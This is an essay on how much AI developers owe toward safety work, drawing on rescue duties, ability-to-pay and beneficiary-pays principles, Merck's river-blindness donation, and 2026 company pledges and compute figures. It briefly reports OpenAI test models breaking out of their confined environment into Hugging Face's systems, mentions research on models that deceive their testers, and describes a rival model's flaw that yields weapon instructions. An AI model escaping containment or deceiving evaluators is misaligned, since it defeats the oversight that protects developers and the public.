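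Metapsychology's reviewer of *What We Owe to Each Other* objects that this principle seems to be only one of Scanlon's moral intuitions. The objection has some force, because the theory is supposed to tell us what is wrong by asking what people could reasonably reject, but here a prior sense of what is wrong seems to settle what is reasonable. Still, few people would defend someone who says nothing because she can't be bothered.

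For a developer, the Rescue Principle covers the flaw in the rival's model. Helpfulness covers smaller matters, such as an error in a widely used safety test that has led a university group to misread its results for months. It supports much less where a competitor would pay for the information, since giving it away is then a real sacrifice. (Whether developers may treat safety methods as their property is a further question.)

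### Companies as rescuers

In *The Obligations of Transnational Corporations*, Hsieh (2004) considered whether a company can have this kind of duty. He started from John Rawls's theory of international justice, under which the governments of rich countries normally have the duty to assist people in developing economies. Hsieh argued that companies from rich countries that operate in poorer ones acquire a limited version of that duty under some conditions.

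In a later talk, reported in Wharton's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, he applied Scanlon's Rescue Principle to drug companies and the AIDS epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa. He thought the companies' programmes met three conditions: the plight was urgent, the companies were in a position to relieve it, and the sacrifice was moderate. He wanted managers to rank claims instead of balancing them against one another. A company would meet the claim of rescue first, up to a limit built into the principle, and then return to making money.

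In a lecture the previous autumn, Hsieh wanted to work out when a company may properly answer a call for help, and said he was not necessarily urging business to do more. Showing that a company may help is a weaker conclusion than showing that it must. His paper *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?* (2009) does assign companies a responsibility, but derives it from the duty not to cause harm, which again comes close to the contribution principle.

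Dunfee (2006), in *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes Have Special Obligations?*, made the bolder claim that a company with a unique ability to rescue the victims of a catastrophe must devote substantial resources to its best efforts to help them. He set the minimum at the largest of four figures: what the company spent on social projects in its most recent year, its five-year trend, the average for its industry and the national average. If these were $20 million, $25 million, $10 million and $30 million, the company would have to spend at least $30 million on the rescue. Dunfee allows a company to spend less if it is in financial trouble, and to continue other social projects that have an equally compelling rationale.

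Dunfee's formula has the advantage of producing a number, which neither Singer nor Scanlon offers. But none of its four figures depends on how many people are in danger or what it would take to save them. A company that gives generously also raises its own minimum for later years, so it has a reason to give less. The formula is easier to defend as a way of redirecting money that companies already spend on good causes than as a measure of what victims can claim.

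It is also unclear how many AI dangers require a *unique* ability. Perhaps only one company knows about the flaw in the rival's model, but several developers and many universities could do useful research on why models deceive their testers.

### Merck and river blindness

The best-known case of corporate rescue began with ivermectin, a Merck drug for livestock. Roy Vagelos, who ran Merck's research and later the company, described it in Neill's interview *A conversation with P. Roy Vagelos* (2014). In 1981 a Merck scientist, Mohammed Aziz, told him that 18 million people had river blindness, an infection with parasitic worms whose larvae get into the eyes. No good drug existed for it. Aziz gave patients in Senegal one tablet of ivermectin, and when he returned a month later, the larvae were gone.

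The people who needed the tablets could not pay for them. Merck hoped to sell the drug to governments, but neither the American government nor any African one had the money in its budget, although Vagelos says the programme needed only about $2 million to start. The *New York Times* then ran a magazine cover story about what Merck would do with the drug. In 1987 the company announced that it would give ivermectin free to anyone who needed it, for as long as they needed it. According to the Mectizan Donation Program, which runs the scheme, Merck has now given nearly five billion treatments, including those for a second disease added later.

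It is hard to say what this cost. Merck pays for making the tablets and shipping them to the port of entry, as *The Contributions of Onchocerciasis Control and Elimination Programs* records, and values each tablet at $1.50. Turner, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Economic evaluations of onchocerciasis interventions*, report three very different figures for the tablets given between 2005 and 2011:

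| Way of valuing the tablets | Total, 2005–2011 |
|---|---|
| Stated value | $3.8 billion |
| Price of generic versions | About $600 million |
| Price of generic versions, less possible tax savings | About $180 million |

The lowest figure is about $26 million a year. Turner and colleagues warn against relying on it too heavily, because Merck's manufacturing costs are secret and a huge free supply itself lowers the price of generics. But a duty of rescue depends on the donor's sacrifice, which may be a small part of the gift's advertised value. Likewise, an AI developer may announce that it has given researchers $10 million worth of free use of its models, but the gift cost it very little if the computers would otherwise have stood idle.

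By 1987 Merck had a duty to make its drug available, because it had a safe remedy for people who were going blind, nobody else had anything as good, and governments had declined to pay a fairly small sum. Merck might have met that duty more cheaply, for example by letting others make the tablets. Its promise to supply everyone indefinitely, at a cost no one could predict, looks like generosity rather than duty, although countries that built health programmes on it could later complain if Merck stopped.

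It is less clear whether Merck had a duty to make the earlier decision to develop the drug for people. Merck paid for trials of a medicine that might not have worked, for patients who would never be customers, and other bodies could have funded the work. Paying for AI safety research outside the company is more like this decision than like handing over the finished tablets.

### Telling a rival and funding a university

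A duty of rescue is clearest when the danger is grave, the rescuer can avert it with little sacrifice, and no one else is better placed to act.

The developer that found the flaw in its rival's model meets all four conditions. Instructions for a weapon could kill many people. The rival can fix the flaw once it knows about it, and as far as the developer can tell, nobody else has noticed. Sending the details takes an engineer a few hours. If a government laboratory has already reported the same flaw, the developer no longer has a duty to tell the rival, because there is nothing left for it to do.

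The developer may also have to admit that its own model once had the flaw, but admitting to a repaired flaw is only a slight sacrifice. If it stays silent, the rival may suffer an embarrassing accident and lose customers, but the chance to win those customers is not a decent excuse for silence. A shopkeeper who sees that the floor next door is rotten may hope to win his neighbour's trade, but he should still warn his neighbour about the floor.

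In his interview, Vagelos describes a company that kept silent. While Merck was racing to develop the first statin, a type of drug that lowers cholesterol, it heard a rumour that a similar compound from the Japanese company Sankyo had caused tumours in animals. Vagelos telephoned Sankyo and was told, "It's an industry secret." Merck stopped its trials at once because it could not expose patients to a possible risk of cancer. Merck later resumed the trials, the drug proved safe, and in 1987 it became the first statin on the market.

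This is only Vagelos's account, and Sankyo may have had reasons he did not know. But an answer from Sankyo could have protected Merck's patients if the rumour was true, or spared people with dangerous cholesterol levels a delay if it was false. Sankyo did not make Merck's drug and had no part in any risk the drug posed. If it owed Merck's patients an answer, it was because it had the information and could share it with little effort.

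Suppose the developer considers giving a university $50 million a year for ten years to study how AI systems deceive people. Such deception may be as dangerous as a weapon, but the money prevents harm only if the researchers find something that developers adopt and that works on models that do not yet exist. The total cost of $500 million may be moderate for a very rich company, but it is not slight. Governments, foundations and other developers could pay instead, and some of them may be better judges of research. There will still be work to do after ten years, so the developer cannot complete this kind of help the way it can complete sending a message.

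Helping can also harm people other than the giver. *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* distinguishes costs to the helper, to the recipient and to ideals, all of which bear on a duty to help. For example, a university group that depends on one developer may hesitate to criticise it, which harms the group and the ideal of independent research. Warning a rival does not have this drawback.

Some kinds of outside help fall in between. For example, a developer could let the university test its unreleased model for a month. This is a greater burden than sending a message, but only the developer can provide that access, and the commitment ends after a month.

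### How much can a duty of rescue demand?

A sceptic might deny that companies owe strangers any help. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Help and beneficence* describes a minimal view on which helping someone is always praiseworthy, but is required only if we have some special relation to them. A developer has no such relation to people endangered by a rival's model. The view has some appeal because it lets a company know in advance whom it must answer to and stops critics from blaming it for every unmet need.

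This view has trouble with emergencies, as the encyclopedia points out, because it allows you to walk past the drowning child. A defender could make an exception for direct encounters, where rescuer and victim are physically close. This would cover the child but not people on another continent. Singer replies that distance once mattered because we knew little about faraway people and could do little for them. An engineer who has just watched a rival's model describe a weapon knows a good deal about the danger and can alert the rival about as quickly as a passerby could reach the child.

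Other critics accept some duty to strangers but think Singer's is far too demanding. Davis (2023) describes two standard views of what we owe distant strangers. The demanding view requires affluent people to give up much more than they do, even if this makes their own lives worse, while the moderate view requires less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* describes an extreme version of the demanding view, on which you must always do whatever has the best outcome and so must sacrifice your life to save two other people.

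Singer does not think this counts against his principle, since it may just mean that most of us behave badly. But he points out that giving too much can defeat its own purpose. A country that gave away 40% of its national income might shrink its economy so much that it gave less than if it had stopped at 25%. Similarly, a developer with $100 billion in revenue would give $25 billion if it gave 25% to safety research. If giving 40% made it fall behind competitors and halved its revenue, it would give only $20 billion.

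This still leaves a very large sum, and a less demanding principle seems enough to explain why we must save the child in the pond. Barry (2012) argues in *How Much for the Child?* that we are ordinarily required to make only moderate sacrifices, even to save a child who is dying in front of us. Cases that seem to require more are special, for instance because the parties ought to share the burden. If Barry is right, a developer must still warn its rival, but the drowning child case does not support a duty to spend to the point of serious sacrifice.

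The complaint that a duty to help demands too much is also weaker for companies than for people. A person who gives away almost everything loses friendships, hobbies and time with her children. A company has no personal life to lose, and though its staff and investors do, a developer could give a lot before their lives got noticeably worse.

### Victims nobody can name

The duty to rescue seems to extend to people the rescuer cannot identify, just as a driver with bad brakes has duties to strangers he could not name. A hiker who notices that a plank in a footbridge has rotted through ought to put up a sign, even if the path is empty. The same reasoning seems to apply to the flaw in the rival's model, even though, unlike in the case of the child in the pond, nobody can say who would die if a criminal found the flaw, and perhaps no one would.

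The lack of a particular victim matters more when help is expensive. Suppose the ten-year research fund would cost $500 million and lower everyone's chance of dying in an AI disaster by one in a million. With eight billion people in the world, it would save 8,000 lives on average, at $62,500 each. Singer would add up the lives and probably conclude that the developer should pay, unless the money would do more good elsewhere. Under Scanlon's theory, we compare the objections of individuals and cannot add many small ones together to make a large one. If we judge each person's objection by her risk beforehand, she can complain only that the developer passed up a one-in-a-million improvement in her chances. It is doubtful that this outweighs an investor's objection to the cost. The warning raises no such conflict, because nobody has a serious objection to sending it.

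### Other possible rescuers

Singer denies that the presence of other people reduces anyone's duty. If several bystanders have noticed the child and are doing nothing, you must still go in. This is plausible for a single urgent act. With a long and expensive task, it matters much more who does what. Some philosophers think the duty then belongs to the group as a whole until a fair procedure divides it up. On their view, a developer's duty might be to help arrange a common research fund and pay its part. (Whether it must pay more when the others refuse is a question about fair shares.)

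A developer may also say that public safety is the government's job. Singer answered the same objection to famine relief by saying that those who refuse to give must show that their refusal makes government action more likely. Merck had sought government funding before it gave the drug away. A developer that has never asked for public funding of safety research, or has lobbied against it, is in a poor position to use this excuse.

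### The shareholders' money

Several people at Hsieh's talk doubted that the Rescue Principle applies to companies. One said that firms "are not passers-by" and that any obligations belong to their owners. Another asked whether a cab driver must stop to rescue someone if he does not own the cab.

Surely a taxi driver who sees someone drowning must stop to help, and an owner who docked his pay for the lost fare would be behaving badly. But if the driver gave a tenth of each week's takings to a lifeguard school, the owner could fairly object that the driver should use his own money. The managers of an AI company are in much the same position. Shareholders have no reasonable complaint if an engineer spends an afternoon writing to a rival about a dangerous flaw that only the company knows about. But shareholders can give to a university themselves, as Hart and Zingales conceded in their reply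 to Milton Friedman, so managers who want to give $500 million on their behalf must have a better reason than the need for rescue.

### Uncertain dangers

Famine was certain and river blindness was already taking people's sight, but AI might never cause a catastrophe. A developer may therefore say that it cannot have a duty to rescue people from one.

The duty cannot depend on certainty, though. Suppose the walker sees a shape in the pond that is probably a coat but has a one in ten chance of being a child. She has to go and look, because getting wet is a small burden even if nine times in ten it is for nothing. If more people were at risk, an even smaller chance should make her look. Likewise, a developer should report the string of nonsense even if it is unsure whether the string could help anyone build a weapon. The rival can then settle the doubt with little effort by testing it.

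The argument is weaker for research, because years may pass before anyone can tell whether the money did any good, or even whether the danger was real. The same money could also prevent harm elsewhere. Turner and colleagues found estimates of $3 to $30 for each year of healthy life gained by handing out ivermectin annually, usually excluding the cost of the tablets. At $30 a year, $500 million would buy more than 16 million healthy years if the programmes could absorb that much money, which they probably couldn't. Someone who believes that AI could kill billions may still think research is the better use. But a principle that the rich should prevent great harm wherever they can do so cheaply does not automatically require an AI company to spend its money on AI safety. That would require a further reason specific to the developer, such as its unusual skills or the profit it makes from the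 technology.

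## Do greater capability and profit increase what a developer owes?

Unlike an equally rich oil company, a frontier developer is good at AI safety work and expects to profit from AI, and both differences might increase its duty to pay for safety. Critics sometimes say that the most capable companies should therefore do the most. "Capable" can mean that a company has the money, staff and access to strong models that it needs to reduce danger, or that its models can do difficult things, some of which may be harmful.

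A developer owes more under the contribution principle as its models become more powerful. A model that can break into a hospital's computers needs more testing than one that can only draft the hospital's letters, however rich its developer is. The harder question is whether a developer owes more if its income doubles but its models stay the same.

The two senses overlap a little, since a strong model can also help reduce danger. The British government plans a laboratory that will use frontier models to detect disease outbreaks early, and only a company with such a model could offer one.

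### The ability to pay

The ability-to-pay principle holds that those best able to reduce a harm should bear more of the cost, whoever caused it. Philosophers have developed it most fully in debates about which countries should pay for cutting emissions and adapting to climate change.

In an influential 1999 paper, "Global Environment and International Inequality", Henry Shue argued that when several parties all have a duty to contribute to a common project, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. They give up less that matters when they pay the same amount. A $10 million bill might close a company that has $20 million but would hardly affect one that has $20 billion.

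The main objection is that the principle ignores fault. Under it, a neighbour who has saved carefully all her life would owe more for cleaning a river than a poorer neighbour who emptied paint into it. Shue accepted that his principle ignores fault. This mattered less for climate change, because he thought an argument from past harm also showed that the rich industrial countries should bear the initial costs. In AI, however, the richest company may not be the one that creates the most danger.

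Simon Caney combined the two ideas in "Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged" (2010). On his view, those who cause emissions should pay first, except where paying would push them into poverty. Those with the ability to pay should then cover the rest, such as harm from emitters who have died or who could not have known their emissions were harmful. Among the rich, he asks more of those whose wealth arose unjustly. For AI, the rest might include damage from a model whose maker has gone bankrupt, and research on problems that nobody can trace to one company. It is probably a smaller share than in the climate case, since most frontier developers are still in business and have long known of the dangers they warn about.

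Shue's principle, as he worded it, also covers only how to divide a cost among parties who already have a duty to contribute. It does not establish who those parties are. Under this principle, the oil company's wealth alone therefore cannot give it a duty to contribute. If a developer has that duty for another reason, such as the risk it creates, its wealth can increase its share.

It can also be hard to tell how much a company is able to pay. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* reports that Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion. But Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, against about $900.9 billion of commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About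 $70.7 billion of that falls due within twelve months, slightly more than the $68 billion Anthropic would bring in over four quarters at the latest quarter's revenue of $17 billion.

Anthropic's compute commitments may leave it little to spare, but it chose them, so they don't excuse it from what it owes others. This argument is weaker if the company could not stay in business without the compute. Even then, a company short of cash can give shares, so a high valuation gives it some ability to pay.

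### Profiting from a danger

The beneficiary-pays principle holds that those who gain from a harmful or risky activity should bear more of its burdens. Daniel Butt's "On Benefiting from Injustice" (2007) defends a narrow version. He argues that people who innocently gain from a wrong can owe something to its victims if the wrongdoer cannot or will not compensate them. He thinks that someone who sincerely condemns the wrong cannot be content to keep its benefits while the victims remain uncompensated.

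Suppose a developer skips tests that it owed the public, its model causes a blackout, and the developer goes bankrupt. A chipmaker earned $5 million from the chips that trained the model and didn't know the tests had been skipped. Butt's argument implies that the chipmaker may owe the victims something, but no more than the $5 million it gained. The argument would not apply if the developer had taken every precaution it owed, because there would have been no wrong.

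Edward Page's "Give It Up for Climate Change" (2012) defends a broader form for climate change, in which countries pay according to the wealth they have gained from activities that warm the planet. This would also cover a country that grew rich on coal before anybody knew the harm it did.

The usual objection is that people may owe nothing for gains they made innocently. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. He denied that enjoying the broadcasts obliges you to give up a day when your turn comes. Likewise, a café next to a developer's office may sell more lunches as the developer grows, but few people would think it owes money to safety research.

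A developer is not much like the café, since it chose the risky activity and runs it for profit. But the contribution principle already covers companies that run risky activities, so the developer's profit adds fairly little to the case. Benefit matters more for suppliers and investors, who may gain a great deal while doing little to create the risk. Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon holds 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%. At the first-day trading price it quotes, $111.50 a share, those stakes were worth about $214 billion and $198 billion.

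Asking Amazon to pay on top of Anthropic risks charging Amazon twice, because whatever Anthropic spends already comes partly out of Amazon's stake. If Anthropic gave away $75 billion of its own shares, for example, Amazon would bear roughly $11 billion of that because its portion of the company would shrink. Users also benefit, and they pay their part if developers raise prices to cover the cost of safety.

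Someone who thinks developers owe little can reasonably reply to both principles that a company that grows rich by selling people what they want has taken nothing from them, and pays tax on its profits like anyone else. If the rich should contribute more to public safety, governments can tax them and elected politicians can decide how to spend the money. This reply is persuasive about wealth in general, but less persuasive where the company's own activity created the need for the spending, and where the government makes other taxpayers pay. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that in October 2026 Britain gave an extra £120 million to its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Taxpayers who did not build those models are therefore helping to pay for testing them.

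### Combining the grounds

In "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001), David Miller proposed a "connection theory" of who should put things right when someone is in a bad situation. The connection may be that a party caused the situation, is to blame for it, is best able to help, or belongs to the same community as the victim. Miller later added benefit as another connection. He thought any of these could be enough to make a party responsible when no one else has a stronger connection, because it matters most that the victim has somebody to turn to. When several parties have connections, the one with the strongest should do the most.

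On Miller's theory, a chipmaker might owe something without being at fault, because it supplies the hardware, profits from the sale and has the means to help. Together, these make a stronger connection than any one of them alone. But Miller offered no formula for comparing connections and relied on people's judgement, so two fair-minded people could accept his theory and still disagree about whether supplying the chips counts for more than writing the software.

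Iris Marion Young was writing about sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt has not locked anyone in a factory, and no court would hold her liable. But she takes part in an arrangement that predictably produces such factories, and Young argued that everyone who takes part shares a responsibility to change it. In "Responsibility and Global Justice" (2006) she named four things that people should consider when deciding what to do about it:

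- **Power:** how much influence they have over the process. A developer can delay a release, and a chipmaker can decide whom to supply.
- **Privilege:** how much they gain from the arrangement. Founders and early investors in AI companies have gained the most.
- **Interest:** how much they want the outcome to change. People in danger have the strongest interest, so Young gave even the victims of an injustice some responsibility for ending it.
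- **Collective ability:** whether they belong to an organisation that can already act together. Several developers in the same trade association could set up a common research fund more easily than scattered users could.

Interest is a poor basis for dividing costs, because it would make the hospital pay for being easy to hack. Young meant her list to help people decide where to act, and she did not use it to divide costs. She also wanted to avoid blaming people, since those who feel accused tend to defend themselves instead of helping. In her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Martha Nussbaum objected that people who ignore such a responsibility year after year must at some point deserve blame, because otherwise they could ignore it forever. Nussbaum seems right, because if a developer could never deserve blame for doing nothing, Young's responsibility would be hard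 to tell from charity.

### A bill of 100 for three firms

Suppose three firms need safety work that costs 100 in total. Firm A trains the most powerful models but is fairly poor. Firm B trains weaker models and sells a lot of them. Firm C makes the chips that both use and is the richest. Each of the first three rows of the table divides the cost on a single ground, and the other rows combine grounds.

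| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By risk created | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| By wealth | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| By benefit | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Average of all three | 40 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| Half by risk, a quarter each by wealth and benefit | 45 | 32.5 | 22.5 |
| 70 by risk, the other 30 by wealth | 48 | 30 | 22 |
| By risk, but A pays no more than 45 | 45 | 35.6 | 19.4 |

In the last row, A can't afford its full 60, so B and C cover the missing 15 in proportion to their wealth (30 to 50).

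C can fairly object to the wealth rule, because it would pay half the bill while creating a tenth of the risk, and it may have earned most of its money from chips for computer games and weather forecasts. A could object to the risk rule because its share of the bill would be three times its share of the wealth. That objection is reasonable if the bill is for general research, but weak if it is for precautions on A's own models, because A could avoid that cost by not training them. B has most reason to object to the benefit rule, under which it pays as much as A but creates half as much risk. It could also object to the last row, where it pays 5.6 extra because A is short of money, perhaps after spending too much on growth.

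Mixed rules also weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. If A lowers its share of the risk by ten points, it saves 10 under the risk rule but only 3.3 under the average of all three, because its shares on the other two grounds have not changed. This favours a rule that gives risk the most weight.

The rule that allocates 70 according to risk and 30 according to wealth is probably the easiest to defend. It follows Caney in making firms pay for the risks traceable to them and using wealth only to divide the remainder. Nobody knows that the remainder is 30, but A pays between 40 and 48 and C between 19 and 27 under all four mixed rules, so the exact weights matter less than whether C should pay at all. If C should not, A pays 66.7 and B pays 33.3 under the risk rule.

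### What companies gave in October 2026

Companies announced three large gifts within two weeks of each other in October 2026. Most of what the gifts pay for is not safety investment, meaning work that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, although news reports tended to connect them with worries about AI safety.

| Pledge | What the company gives | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of its shares, and perhaps more later | Undecided; possibly donations, payments to groups of people, and help for workers |
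| Nvidia's gift to British researchers | Compute that it values at $250 million over five years | Research on the safety and security of AI agents |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £200 million, mostly in compute and free use of models | Detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments |

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026) describes the first. If stockholders approve, the company will commit 5% of its shares to a new fund. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. At the November offer price, 5% of the company was worth about $75 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* adds that about 20% of the shares would go to public purposes, counting the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their own equity and a scheme that matches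 employees' donations. The founders' pledge is closer to what Milton Friedman recommended, since they are giving their own money.

Anthropic's one detailed example of what the fund might do concerns jobs. It had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effect on jobs, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that this money would go to research trials and evaluations of public policies. Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the company, arguing that the work has both commercial and public value. The fund may still give to outside safety groups, but the plan doesn't require it to.

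On the five tests, the fund currently looks more like charity than payment of a debt. If Anthropic dropped the plan tomorrow, no worker or researcher could complain of being wronged. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, a structure it chose over a charity to allow movement between different kinds of giving. As of 21 October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The National reports that Elon Musk recommended "giving the shares directly to the public". Owning the shares would give people a right to them that a fund's potential beneficiaries do not have.

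The amount is also largely Anthropic's choice. A trust elects most of the company's board (The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?*), so ordinary investors will have little say over the later 2% steps, and the public will have none.

The answer is less simple under the tests of blame and law, because the fund could be one way of fulfilling an imperfect duty to people whom AI puts out of work. Requiring companies to pay for this would not be absurd either. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that taxes on "relevant companies" could finance a universal basic income, according to Fortune. If he is right, the fund is a voluntary version of what a government could fairly require, though for job losses and not for safety.

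Nvidia's gift is the closest of the three to safety investment. Nvidia promises $50 million a year in access to compute for British research on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Most of it will go to the wider field of AI safety and security, and some to three named institutions. One of these, led by University College London, explores new open-source designs for AI and easier ways to develop and deploy it. Such work could make AI safer, but it could also make AI more powerful or more common. Researchers will get the compute through British cloud companies that are Nvidia's partners and customers, so the gift also brings those companies business.

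Nvidia resembles firm C, because it profits from every developer's growth without training most of the models that people fear. Its gift therefore makes more sense as a response to wealth and benefit than to risk. It is small on either ground. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that Nvidia was to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock in November, forty times the whole five-year gift.

The third pledge supports the laboratory that will use frontier models to detect outbreaks. The government is providing £100 million. According to its announcement, which appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and model credits (free use of its models), along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. OpenAI is contributing through a programme that it says sponsors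 trusted developers building defences against biological threats.

The government gives AI's effect on biological risk as one reason for the laboratory. If the developers' models add to that risk, the contribution principle may require the developers to help pay for defences. In that case, the credits are partly something the developers owe. They would not replace safeguards on the models, because a laboratory that finds a new disease quickly does not stop a model from helping someone create it.

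As with Merck's tablets, the credits may cost the companies less than their stated value. But a developer that has committed to buying $900 billion of infrastructure presumably has few idle computers, so the laboratory's use may displace paying customers. Even if the credits cost the full £100 million (about $134 million) and were all used in one year, that would be around 1% of the $12 billion in operating expenses that CNA gives for Anthropic in 2025.

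In September, Anthropic made a less noticed commitment that better fits the definition of safety investment. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation of frontier AI, though it is unclear whether that figure is for each company or both together. Anthropic describes the investment as part of its commitment to let outside evaluators work within the company. Since these evaluators would examine Anthropic's own models, the money looks much more like the cost of precautions the company already owes.

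### Promising before the money comes

All these companies decided what to give after they had become rich. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed that AI companies commit in advance. Under their Windfall Clause, a company would make a binding promise to give away a large part of its profits if those profits ever became enormous relative to the world economy.

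Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year, and a clause requires a company to pay 20% of any annual profit above $1 trillion. A company that earned $1.5 trillion would pay $100 billion, while one that earned $50 billion would pay nothing. The promise has a low expected cost early on, because each company thinks it unlikely that it will ever earn so much, and none knows which of them will.

A signed commitment answers the objection that a company owes nothing for gains it made innocently, because the company owes what it agreed to pay. It also gives later investors fair notice. Anthropic's fund copies part of the idea by growing with the company, but leaves that growth to the board's discretion. Suppose the baseline is $1.5 trillion and the company's value rises by half, to $2.25 trillion. The fund would hold about $158 billion in shares with the extra 2%, and about $113 billion without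 it. Under a binding clause, the board could not withhold the $45 billion difference.

For now, though, the fund would give far more. Anthropic's *revenue* for nine months was about a thirtieth of the $1 trillion in profit at which payments begin under the example clause. The clause is also better suited to sharing wealth than to funding safety research. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to share the gains from AI widely, which can reasonably wait until there are gains to share. Safety research has to come earlier, because a company could cause a disaster years before it earned a windfall, or without ever earning one.

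## How much do developers spend on safety, and how much have others asked for?

Anthropic and Nvidia put exact figures on what they planned to give away in October 2026. A developer's spending on safety in its own work is much harder to find out. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic drafted a prospectus that warned investors of catastrophic risks from AI but did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic acknowledged in the draft that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

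For compute, at least, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a percentage.

### Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20%

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) during the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. For the R&D that AI systems themselves carried out, the share was about 12%.

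Anthropic reported spending between 6% and 12% of its R&D compute on safety monitoring. That base excludes the machines that serve customers, although Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described the figure as a share of Anthropic's computing resources. If customers used half of all its compute, 6% of R&D compute would be 3% of the total. The figure also covers only monitoring, which is one kind of safety work.

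The 6% figure is safety's share of all R&D, while the 12% figure is its share of the R&D that AI systems carried out, so the two are not ends of a range. Suppose AI systems carried out a quarter of the R&D, measured by compute. Safety work took 12% of that quarter, which would be 3% of all R&D. The other 3% would then have come from the three-quarters that people led, making safety's share of that work 4%.

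The 6% could understate the effort that goes into safety. Soni reported for Reuters that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it had classed work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers for signs of deceit, for example, may use very little compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies also track how their researchers divide their time, which would help correct for this.

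Anthropic chose the week, the categories and the method, and one week is a small sample. The share would presumably fall during a big training run. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has agreed to let in are also meant to monitor such figures, which would make them easier to trust.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If half of that went to R&D and the July week was typical, the compute for safety work cost roughly $270 million over the six months. Even if all of it had gone to R&D, the figure would be $537 million, about 3% of the company's $16.3 billion revenue. These estimates exclude safety researchers' salaries.

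In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their confined test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. The next month, OpenAI said it was running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work. According to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026), the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI will not bill customers for it.

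The 20% applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors in this way, so comparing it with the 6% doesn't show that OpenAI does three times as much for safety. Suppose the company uses 1,000 units of compute and the system covers 100 of them. Monitoring then adds 20 units, or 2% of what the company used before. If the system covers 500 units, monitoring adds 100, or 10%. The 20% is also added on top of the covered work, so OpenAI now uses 120 units for every 100 units of that work, and monitoring makes up a sixth of the total.

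The two companies were also paying for different things. Monitoring is a running cost, like a night watchman's wages, whereas much of Anthropic's 6% presumably went on research, which is more like designing a better lock. A developer could do a lot of one and hardly any of the other. (OpenAI's 20% also has nothing to do with the 20% of its compute that it promised to safety research in 2023.)

Neither percentage includes the cost of delays. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August while it strengthened its research systems, and a company that delays a model can lose sales without spending anything on safety work. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, passes on Dario Amodei's list of choices that he says show Anthropic's commitment. They include delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biology questions very aggressively, and pledging 5% of its shares to the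 public benefit fund. The pledge is mostly not safety investment, but the delay and the filtering are costs of safety that a share of compute would not include.

Outsiders can't easily put a figure on these costs. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports Amodei's claim in December that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In thezvi's view, the choices were indeed expensive, but other considerations forced Anthropic to make them in several cases. Yet when Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly in October, thezvi thought it was playing down its willingness to accept real costs for safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Anthropic had a reason to stress such costs when its chief executive was answering critics, and a reason not to when it was seeking investors.

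### One-third of R&D budgets

The best-known demand is that major technology companies and public funders devote at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers made it in a 2023 paper, a later version of which appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author, gave the reasons in a University of Oxford press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. She said that AI is powerful and quickly becoming more so, that anything powerful is dangerous unless somebody controls it, and that companies spend far less on safety than on capability. She described the proposed safety spending by companies and funders as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities".

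The first reason supports spending more as models become more powerful, but it doesn't favour a third over a tenth or a half. The call for comparable funding comes closer to implying a number, but a company that spends a third on safety and the rest on capability still spends twice as much on capability. Equal funding would require half for safety, while a quarter might be enough if the two amounts only have to be roughly similar.

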